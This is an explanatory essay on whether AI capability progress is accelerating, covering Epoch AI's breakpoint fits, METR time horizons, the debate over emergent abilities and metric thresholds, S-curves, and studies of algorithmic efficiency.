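To test for a change of slope, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines joined at a bend, tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and chose the one that left the smallest errors, April 8, 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. Epoch describes this in its summary as a 90% acceleration.

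When Epoch re-estimated the speed-up on random resamples of the data, 90% of the estimates fell between 1.3 and 3.1 times. A doubling is therefore only a rough guess, but no speed-up at all would be surprising.

The estimated bend in April 2024 came five months before o1-preview, which makes it hard to credit reasoning models. Even the end of Epoch's 90% interval, August 19, is more than three weeks before o1-preview. The method may explain part of this gap. It fits two lines that must meet, so it can't represent a jump. If o1 brought both a jump and a faster trend, the best-fitting bend would come too early, so that the steeper line had time to reach the new level. The two slopes differ by about 7 points a year, so a jump of roughly 3 points in September would be enough to move the bend back to April. Gemini 1.5 Pro's high score in May also moves the bend earlier, and that score had nothing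 to do with o1.

Any bend found by looking back calls for caution, because a line that can bend at any date will always fit old data at least as well as a straight one. Epoch allowed for this by using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters, and both still favoured the bent line, by factors of about 13 and 6. But these measures treat the date of the bend as one ordinary parameter, which is probably too lenient when that date was chosen as the best of 5,000. Seventeen records are also not many to fit with two lines.

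This test would also find a bend if progress had accelerated gradually. Epoch did not compare its two lines with smooth exponential growth. Its summary of the research behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single breakpoint suggests.

The scale could also be misleading, as it was with ImageNet's error rates. Going from 140 to 150 may not take as much real improvement as going from 120 to 130. If it takes less, steady progress would look like acceleration.

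### A fairer test of the speed-up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses some of these objections by testing each curve on results that were not used to fit it. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked their predictions for the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. A curve therefore gains no advantage merely from being flexible enough to match the data it was fitted to.

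They ran this test on the index, the length of software tasks that models can complete, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a programming benchmark. For the first three combined, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test is stronger evidence for a speed-up than for any particular shape of curve.

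The comparison may slightly overstate the advantage of reasoning models. Companies presumably put their best efforts into the new method once they saw that it worked, so the ordinary models they released afterwards don't show how far the old method could have gone. Developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time. This makes it hard to attribute the improvement to either change alone, but it matters little for whether the trend broke.

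WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is unlike the conditions in which companies have been training their models. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. Epoch points out that the three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It is still unclear whether skills such as writing or legal judgement improved any faster.

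Even taken at face value, this change was much smaller than the one in image recognition, where the error began to fall nearly six times as fast as before. On Epoch's two-line fit, the index was only about 1.4 years ahead of its old trend by November 2025. But a forecast that extended the old line from April 2024 would have been more than 11 points too low by then, a bigger gap than the one between GPT-4 and o1-mini.

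This evidence partly supports both camps. The gradualists expected a well-funded field to progress without large jumps, and it seems to have done so. But the second premise of their argument also makes it natural to extend the smooth curve, which would have been a mistake, because heavy funding seems to have prevented a large jump without keeping the rate of progress constant.

### METR's time horizons

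METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures them in a more natural unit, the time a task takes people. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

On METR's original set of tasks, o1-preview came slightly later than the trend predicted. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 18.7 minutes, so the horizon was doubling about every 258 days. At that rate, o1-preview's 22.2 minutes should have come 64 days after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it took 84. A month later, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was still not a reasoning model, reached 29.6 minutes. The full o1 then reached 39.2 minutes, only about six weeks ahead of the trend up to that point.

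Here too, the growth rate changed more than the level. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled about every 196 days over the full series, which starts in 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. That is the difference between growing about 3.6-fold and about 17-fold in a year. Fox writes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that reasoning models may have caused the change.

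Analysts disagree about when the faster trend began. Epoch fits two lines to the data and puts the change in October 2024, just after o1-preview, with a speed-up of only 40%. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts it in February or March 2024, and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. These estimates differ by more than half a year despite using very similar data, which is a good reason not to treat either date as showing what caused the change.

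The measure has also become less reliable as models have improved. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still too few for a reliable estimate of the best models' horizons. In the data Epoch used, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20.4 hours. At one doubling every 89 days, that interval covers about ten months of progress.

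In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Even a 20% reduction equals only about a month of progress at the recent rate, so the correction doesn't undermine the finding that progress sped up. The upper limit of the test is a bigger problem. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the best model two months before. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure is least informative about the most capable models, which people most want to know about.

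### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

One of those models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. It was strikingly good at hacking. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it might mark an acceleration, especially on tasks that a model carries out alone over many steps. But he warned that it was a single data point, and that the cause might be an unusually large increase in training computation, which Anthropic could not keep repeating.

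The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, argued that Mythos was near the existing trend on Epoch's index. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks a separate trend for hacking tasks and stated that two models released in 2026 had exceeded it. Both claims can be true, because a model can be well ahead of the trend in one skill and close to it on an average of 41 benchmarks. The hacking trend is the relevant one for people defending computer networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this kind of gap between a single skill and the average.

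Some of the confusion came from there being two indexes. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index. According to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, so a bend in Anthropic's chart need not appear in Epoch's.

Later evidence makes a real acceleration at Anthropic more likely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) drew on about eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the change to help from AI and was confident that faster growth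 in training computation was not the reason. This counts against Todd's suggestion as an explanation for the whole period.

The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, concedes that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate. Its author thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

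Public scores give a rough check on METR's range. Anthropic's best model on Epoch's index went from 126.6 in February 2024 to 146.4 in September 2025, or about 12.5 points a year. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 by September 2026, which is about 19 points a year and 1.5 times the earlier rate. That is at the bottom of METR's range, though it is only approximate because the scores come from different editions of the index. The highest score from any company kept rising by about 15 points a year, so part of Anthropic's acceleration on the public index came from catching up with the leaders. Its unreleased models may be further ahead, but outsiders can't easily tell. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts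 that this makes METR's work harder to check.

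## How the choice of metric can create a jump

A model's score can jump even when the model is improving steadily. This can happen with any thresholded metric, which gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. The most common one is exact match, which counts any difference from the correct answer as a failure.

### Twenty steps without a mistake

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is

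exact-match score = p^20

The table compares this with the scores on shorter and longer problems.

| Right per step | Mistakes per 20 steps | Score, 5 steps | Score, 20 steps | Score, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% | 1% | Under 0.001% |
| 90% | 2 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 1 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

A count of mistakes would show steady improvement, but the 20-step scores alone would show a model going from almost never completing the task to usually completing it.

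AI Impacts' measure of years early can go badly wrong on scores like these. Suppose the chance of a mistake at each step halves every year, from 80% to 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The 20-step score is then practically zero, 0.004%, 1.2%, 12% and 36%. On the raw scores, the rise to 1.2% comes 313 years early, which is a large discontinuity by the group's cut-offs. The rise to 12% comes almost nine years early:

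(12.16 − 1.15) / 1.15 − 1 = 8.6 years early

On the logarithm of the score, each of these gains is smaller than the one before, so the same history looks like a slowdown.

Exact match can only make progress look so sudden, though. For the score on a 20-step problem to rise from 10% to 90%, the chance of a mistake at each step has to fall about twentyfold, from 10.9% to 0.5%. A 100-step problem also needs a fall of about twentyfold, from 2.3% to 0.1%. If the chance of a mistake halves every year, either rise takes more than four years. The score on a longer problem starts rising later, but hardly any faster. So a near-vertical jump on an exact-match chart requires either a very fast fall in per-step mistakes or a chart with very few points.

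This effect explains little of the jumps in image recognition and protein structure. The ImageNet contest scored one label per photograph, and the protein score gives partial credit for each amino acid predicted near its true position. Go is closer to the 20-step problem, because a game takes many moves and the Elo rating depends only on who won.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

People began to argue about metrics mainly because of language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper's charts plot scores against the computing power used in training, not dates. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3's scores were close to zero for versions with fewer than 13 billion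 parameters, then rose sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many scored much higher.

Results on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, bear on whether a jump needs a new method. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the test, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance because it was much larger, without the major design changes they had proposed.

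Wei and colleagues also noted that exact-match scoring could make small, compounding improvements look like emergence. On six of their tasks, small models assigned more probability to the right answers as model size increased, even while their scores stayed near chance. But the researchers thought this explanation was incomplete, since many of the jumps were on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

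Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into predictions. They asked models from the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same outputs in two ways. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. Under token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one, it rose smoothly. (Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.)

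They then gave the models many more problems and found that even the small ones beat chance under exact match. Earlier tests had been too short to detect this. A model with a true success rate of 1.2% will, more often than not, get nothing right on a 50-problem test. The plots also covered only four model sizes, and the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so even a gentle curve could look like a step.

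Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, to see whether the pattern held more widely. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified on it appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading, though this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tests use those metrics. As a more direct check, they rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped, using the probability the models gave each option, and the jumps disappeared.

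"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes how researchers deliberately produced jumps by changing the metric. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the reconstructions with an error below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct photographs suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying several in a row correctly.

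Unlike the 20-step chain, the cut-off can create a jump with a single threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model's hidden score improves gradually but the benchmark reports only how often that score exceeds a threshold. The pass rate then tends to jump if the benchmark's tasks are very similar, and to rise more gradually if they are varied. Suppose the hidden score has to exceed 5, and its average over all the tasks rises from 4 to 6. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.5, the pass rate goes from 2% to 98%. With a standard deviation of 3, it goes only from 37% to 63%.

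Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the claimed emergent abilities of language models were products of the analysis, but not that language models can't have such abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

### Jumps that remain on finer metrics

Some later experiments found sharp changes that a smoother metric did not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were two exams and two sets of mathematics problems, models of every size stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2.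 (At that loss, the model gives the actual next token a probability of roughly 11%.)

Scoring the two exams by the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy did not remove the bend. But scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, so this was a change of slope, not a jump in level. It could still badly mislead a forecaster. Loss falls predictably as developers spend more on training, but someone who had tested only models with a loss above 2.2 would have had no sign from these scores that the exams would soon become possible.

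Chance may explain some of the other sharp changes. Developers usually train one large model of each size, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on longer ones. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that hardly could at all. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Anyone who trained a single model of each size would probably have seen the jump.

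The same split appeared when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so exact match didn't create these groups. They also found a similar split on MMLU after randomly resetting the final layers of a small language model 80 times and retraining the whole model each time. The MMLU result is less impressive than it sounds, because the two groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format.

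Jumps also appear within the training of a single model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed small models through training on tasks such as repeating an earlier sequence. The probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Because probability is a continuous measure, a threshold can't have caused this jump. The rise coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. When the researchers transplanted the new attention patterns into the copy saved just before the rise, that copy gained most of the ability.

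These models had at most 410 million parameters, and the tasks were simple. Nobody has shown that a strategically important ability in a leading model arrived this way. But the results rule out the strongest version of the mirage argument, that a continuous metric always reveals a smooth curve.

Forecasters still have good reason to prefer continuous metrics. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that such metrics made results on five benchmarks more than 80% predictable using 0.01% of the target computing power. Other tests remain hard to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. The other 28 included tasks with sudden breakthroughs, tasks with no trend, tasks with results too noisy to read, and tasks on which scores got worse as the models improved.

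### Scores without natural units

Even after replacing a thresholded metric with a continuous one, we can't be sure how fast a model is improving, because the units may still be arbitrary. Most benchmarks report the share of their tasks that a model completes. Their makers could have included more easy tasks or more hard ones. Adding tasks of a given difficulty makes progress at that difficulty raise the score more, and progress at other difficulties raise it less.

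Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 20, 40 and 60 on some benchmark. If all we know is that a higher score is better, we could just as well square the scores or take their square roots, since both keep the models in the same order.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Second gain compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 20 | 40 | 60 | Equal |
| Square, divided by 100 | 4 | 16 | 36 | Larger |
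| Square root, times 10 | 45 | 63 | 77 | Smaller |

Progress is steady on the first scale, speeds up on the second and slows down on the third. The scores alone give no reason to prefer one scale over the others. This is also why the years-early figures for ImageNet varied with the scale.

A sudden gain of 20 points is also hard to interpret without looking at the tasks. The model might have become much better at most kinds of task, or it might have learned one skill that it needed for 20 similar problems.

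Averaging many benchmarks only partly solves this. Benchmark makers tend to copy one another's formats and aim for similar difficulty, so the distortions may not cancel out. Jumps on twenty benchmarks in the same year may be only a few independent pieces of evidence.

Measurements in time or money mostly avoid this problem. If a model can complete tasks that take people two hours, and last year's model could complete tasks that take one hour, the doubling is in working time rather than in a score that depends on how the test was designed. The same is true of the profit an AI agent makes or the hours it saves an employee. A forecaster still has to decide whether to extend a straight line or an exponential, and the tasks used for timing may not be typical.

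Elo ratings partly avoid jumps created by the choice of metric, because whoever picks the tasks doesn't decide what a gap between two ratings means. But gaining 200 points at the top may still be much easier or harder than gaining 200 points at the bottom.

Some comparisons hold even when a benchmark's units are arbitrary. A benchmark can show which of two models is better at its tasks, or how many months a cheaper model took to match an expensive one. It can also show that one group of models is improving faster than another, if both pass through the same range of scores. If older models took two years to go from 40 to 60 and newer ones took six months, the newer ones improved faster over that range on any scale that ranks scores in the same order. Epoch's comparison of reasoning models with other models depends less on the choice of scale where the two groups' scores overlap.

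### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.5% when the benchmark was released. Less than six months later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), also from the foundation, reported a best like-for-like score of 62.7%. Over the same period, Epoch's broad index kept rising at about its usual 15 points a year.

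The table adds a score for Claude Opus 5 from July and converts all the scores to log-odds, which is another scale that keeps the order:

log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% | 6.9 |

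Measured in percentage points, progress seems to have more than tripled in speed, from about 7 points a month before late July to 24 a month afterwards. Measured in log-odds, it was about 1 a month in both periods. We can't tell from the scores which description is better. By either measure, models improved enormously at these puzzles in half a year.

The jump is also compatible with the steady rise in Epoch's index. At its usual pace, the index gained about seven points between March and September. In Epoch's model, the effect of that gain on a benchmark depends on how steeply the benchmark's scores rise with capability. With a slope of 0.1, a seven-point gain would raise a score from 50% to 67%. With a slope of a little over 0.8, the same gain would raise a score from 0.5% to 62.7%. ARC-AGI-3 may be that steep, perhaps because many of its environments demand the same few skills. Alternatively,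 models may have improved more at this kind of puzzle than at most other things. The two trends alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The two September scores come from the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to the model and carries out the actions it chooses. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The other uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the record of what has happened so far that the model can draw on. Changing the harness moved the score by 6.4 in log-odds, more than the 5.8 between the March and September scores on the like-for-like measure.

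A chart that ran from 0.5% in March to 99.9% in September would therefore combine progress in models with a change in test conditions. The right figure for measuring a trend is 62.7%. The 99.9% figure indicates what people could do with the model in September if they had OpenAI's software, which may matter more for judging effects on the world. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

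### When nearly right is worth nothing

A cyberattack that fails at the last step may achieve nothing, and a proof with one gap in it isn't a proof. In such cases exact match measures what people care about, and a smooth rise in an AI's success rate per step could mislead them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability that jumps on a pass-or-fail metric but improves continuously on a finer one should still count as emergent. The term may well fit what the model can accomplish, even if it perhaps doesn't fit the model itself.

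Even so, a threshold in the metric reflects a threshold in real-world usefulness only if people can't easily fix near misses. If a person can repair one mistake in each answer to the 20-step problem, the success rates at 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% accuracy per step are 7%, 39%, 74% and 98%, compared with 1%, 12%, 36% and 82% without help. With that help, the AI becomes useful earlier, and its usefulness grows over a longer period.

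Retrying can make an even bigger difference. A model that succeeds 1.2% of the time has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. This helps a mathematician who has a program that checks proofs automatically, or an attacker whose failures go unnoticed. It doesn't help if a failed attempt alerts the defenders, or if nobody can tell which of the 100 answers is right. For some dangerous tasks, then, a score of 1% is already alarming, and the later jump to 80% changes less than it appears to on the chart.

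MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, shows how checking can soften the effect of a strict threshold. An AI has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the new version must give exactly the same outputs. The AI can run the original as often as it likes, so it can find and correct its own mistakes by comparing outputs. Tom Adamczewski, who develops the benchmark, said on Epoch's podcast that AI systems had rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks. They had not finished the hardest programs, of around 100,000 lines, but he thought a larger computing budget might be enough. The size of program an AI can rebuild is also a more natural scale for the results than a pass rate.

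Epoch's Greg Burnham described three occasions on which many tests became much easier at about the same time: around GPT-4, with the first reasoning models, and when coding agents began to work reliably. A jump on several different tests at once is harder to attribute to any one scoring rule, but its size still varied by test. Some mathematics benchmarks became useless as soon as o1 appeared. Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, also rose sharply, but by his account the test was not exhausted until the winter of 2025. The models had really improved, though each test's design affected how large the improvement looked.

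A jump created by the choice of metric can still have the effects of a real jump if three conditions hold. First, the real-world outcome has to depend on the same threshold as the metric. Second, retrying or repairing failed attempts has to be too expensive, too slow or too risky to turn near misses into successes. Third, the rise has to be quick compared with the time other people need to respond. If a success rate takes four years to go from 10% to 90%, defenders get many warnings. A fully automatic attack on a well-monitored network might meet all three conditions. Most office work fails the second, because somebody can usually correct a draft.

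Even a real jump of this kind can be predictable. If the rate of mistakes per step halves every year, a 20-step task with a success rate of 12% today will reach about 36% next year and 60% the year after. The forecaster needs only a rough estimate of the number of steps. If the task takes 40 steps instead of 20, it will reach 60% about a year later than forecast. But the forecast requires a record of how often the model fails at each step, which a pass-or-fail benchmark doesn't provide.

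## How a smooth trend can be built from separate jumps

Several jumps can add up to a straight line, and researchers' habits can hide large advances behind small gains, just as a thresholded metric can make steady progress look sudden. People who expect smooth progress extrapolate from past smooth curves, so it matters what produced those curves.

### Researchers who stop at the record

On ImageNet, the record error fell fairly smoothly for years, although only about ten advances, one of which was more computing power, accounted for most of the improvement. With so few advances, each might have been expected to produce a visible step. Greenblatt, in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, suggests that the pursuit of records acts as a control system that smooths progress. Researchers want to set a new record, but most have little reason to go far beyond it. On this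 account, a team with a weak idea keeps tuning its program until it passes the record, while a team with a strong idea can stop early.

Greenblatt's example is batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between a network's layers. Removing it from the image programs of the time would have made them much worse, even after retuning. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record top-5 error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. There was still room for improvement on the test, since ResNet reached 3.57% in the same year. ResNet's proportional improvement on 4.82% was about eleven times as large as batch normalisation's on 4.94%. Greenblatt treats ResNet as an exceptional case in which it was easy to beat the record by a wide margin.

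One example and one exception are weak evidence, and Greenblatt calls the post quick and not thorough. One could test the idea by comparing how much each new technique improved the record with how much worse programs perform without it. If the loss from removing a technique is usually much larger than the original gain, the record has understated the size of the advances.

Readers disagreed in the comments about what this means for advanced AI. One accepted that the incentives add more points to the curve but thought they barely change the chance of a jump just before AGI. Another expected the same incentives to apply then, with many people working hard for tiny improvements to a fairly mature technology. This commenter thought jumps come with the first few inventions in a field, as with early aeroplanes, so the chance of a jump depends on whether AGI develops from today's methods or begins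 a new line of development. A reply suggested that researchers may not search the space of ideas efficiently, so a simple and powerful discovery could still come late.

The first commenter seems right that filling in a curve doesn't prevent a later jump. But if Greenblatt is correct, the smooth curve is also weaker evidence against a later jump. Suppose a smooth curve has a 90% chance of appearing if all advances are small, and a 30% chance if some are large. Seeing a smooth curve then triples the odds that all advances are small. If the habit of stopping at the record raises the 30% to 80%, the same curve barely changes the odds.

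Progress may also be smooth because it comes from many small discoveries. Greenblatt's follow-up, *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress*, considers this, along with the possibility that engineers improve many parts of a system at once. If discoveries are independent and of equal size, a field that averages four a year will typically be about 50% above or below its average in any given year, while one that averages 100 will be only about 10% off. This is a better reason to expect smoothness in a crowded field, because each step is small.

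### Averages that hide a leap

Suppose an index is the plain average of 20 benchmarks. If one of them leaps by 60 points and the others stay where they are, the index rises by

60 / 20 = 3 points

If each benchmark normally gains 3 points a year, the leap puts its own benchmark 19 years ahead of trend. The other 19 benchmarks make their usual gains that year, so the index rises by 5.85 points instead of 3, which puts it less than one year ahead of trend.

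An index can rise smoothly even if every benchmark in it improves only in jumps. Suppose an index is the plain average of 20 benchmarks, and each year a different one jumps by 60 points while the rest stay the same. The index rises by exactly 3 points a year, and a forecaster who saw only the index couldn't tell that every gain behind it was a jump. A jump on one benchmark is also diluted in Epoch's index, which combines 41 benchmarks, though not as a plain average.

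Averaging hides jumps only if they come at different times. If all 20 benchmarks jump by 60 points together, so does the index. A smooth index is therefore good evidence that no discovery has yet sharply improved most skills at once, though it shows little about how any one skill improved. Yudkowsky expects a discovery that does improve most skills at once.

### One S-shaped curve after another

A method often improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as it approaches its limit. The usual formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve:

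performance = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the method's ceiling, r is how steeply it rises, and m is the time at which it reaches half its ceiling. The table shows the sum of four hypothetical methods, all with r = 1. Each has a ceiling ten times that of the one before and reaches its midpoint five years later.

| Year | Method A | Method B | Method C | Method D | Total | Growth over five years |
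|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 5.7 | – |
| 10 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 67 | 12-fold |
| 15 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 67 | 676 | 10-fold |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 5,000 | 6,103 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9,933 | 11,043 | 1.8-fold |

Up to year 20 the total looks like an ordinary exponential, though every method in it levels off. Then growth nearly stops because there is no fifth method. The total shows almost no sign of this beforehand, but someone tracking the methods separately would know in year 20 that the only one still growing had already reached half its ceiling.

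Computer chips may have followed this kind of pattern. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, measured transistors per square millimetre in the densest chip of each year between 1959 and 2013 from Intel and its forerunner Fairchild. They found six waves, in each of which density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. Six S-curves fitted the data better than two periods of exponential growth, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The data cover only Intel and Fairchild, though, and density across all manufacturers might have risen more smoothly.

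Density stayed fairly close to its long-run trend during the waves. After 1973 it doubled about every 33 months on the exponential fit, a rate at which a tenfold rise takes about nine years. A wave that raised density tenfold in six years therefore left it roughly three years ahead of the trend, and the trend caught up during the flat years that followed.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* applies the same idea to METR's time horizons, but multiplies the curves instead of adding them, on the grounds that reasoning makes a good base model better and is useless without one. Each S-curve grows exponentially at first, and when curves are multiplied, their growth rates add. The product of three equally steep curves therefore starts out growing at three times the rate of a single curve. As the curves level off one by one, growth slows to twice the single-curve rate, then to the single-curve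 rate, then to zero. A fixed set of methods therefore gives growth that slows in stages, and keeping the rate constant requires a supply of new methods.

The paper also fitted curves to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. A single S-curve had its inflection point, where yearly gains begin to shrink, on 6 June 2025. Later results count heavily against this date. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection, so a curve that reached Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 would have been at six hours or more in June 2025. Even in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 4.8 hours. The paper's two-part model puts the inflection for reasoning in June 2026, but METR's tasks can hardly test that date because they are too easy for the best models. Epoch's index showed no slowdown up to September 2026. These failed dates don't refute the paper's general warning, but the fits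 don't show when the supply of new methods will run out.

### How much of the gain comes from a few changes

Studies of algorithmic efficiency look at the separate changes more directly, by estimating how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and a standard collection of news articles. The computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

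That is an average rate, and the statistical model assumed it was smooth by multiplying the effective size of each AI model and its dataset by a factor that grew exponentially with the publication date. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the benefit of extra size or data could change over time, and these predicted held-out results almost as well. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a co-author of the study accepts that the true rate of progress might be much slower, because the statistical model assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time.

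Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual changes behind the average. They first took a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its newer components with older ones. Most of the newer components each saved less than half the computation. The savings also overlapped, so all the tested improvements together, including the move to the transformer itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

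They then compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to match a transformer trained with about 10^15 operations, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, while the advantage from later refinements stayed about the same. Extending these trends to the computing budgets of 2023, around 10^22 operations, gives the following breakdown.

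| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total gain, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better split between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The second row is the Chinchilla rule, which corrected earlier advice known as Kaplan scaling. Developers had been following that advice and using most of a larger compute budget to train a bigger model. Under the Chinchilla rule, they increase model size and training data in equal proportion, and the benefit of doing so also grows with the compute budget.

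The totals are very uncertain because the experiments stopped at around 10^18 operations. Raising or lowering the difference between the two networks' slopes by up to 25% moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860, though the two large changes still account for most of the total. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and suspects that better data explains much of the gain.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives that suspicion some experimental support. It combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. But the earliest recipe was GPT-2, already a transformer, so the experiment couldn't measure the gain from switching to transformers, the biggest item in the table. It also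 tested the models on fairly easy questions, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured text prediction. The two results could both be right if one design change produced most of the gains up to 2017 and better data produced most of them afterwards.

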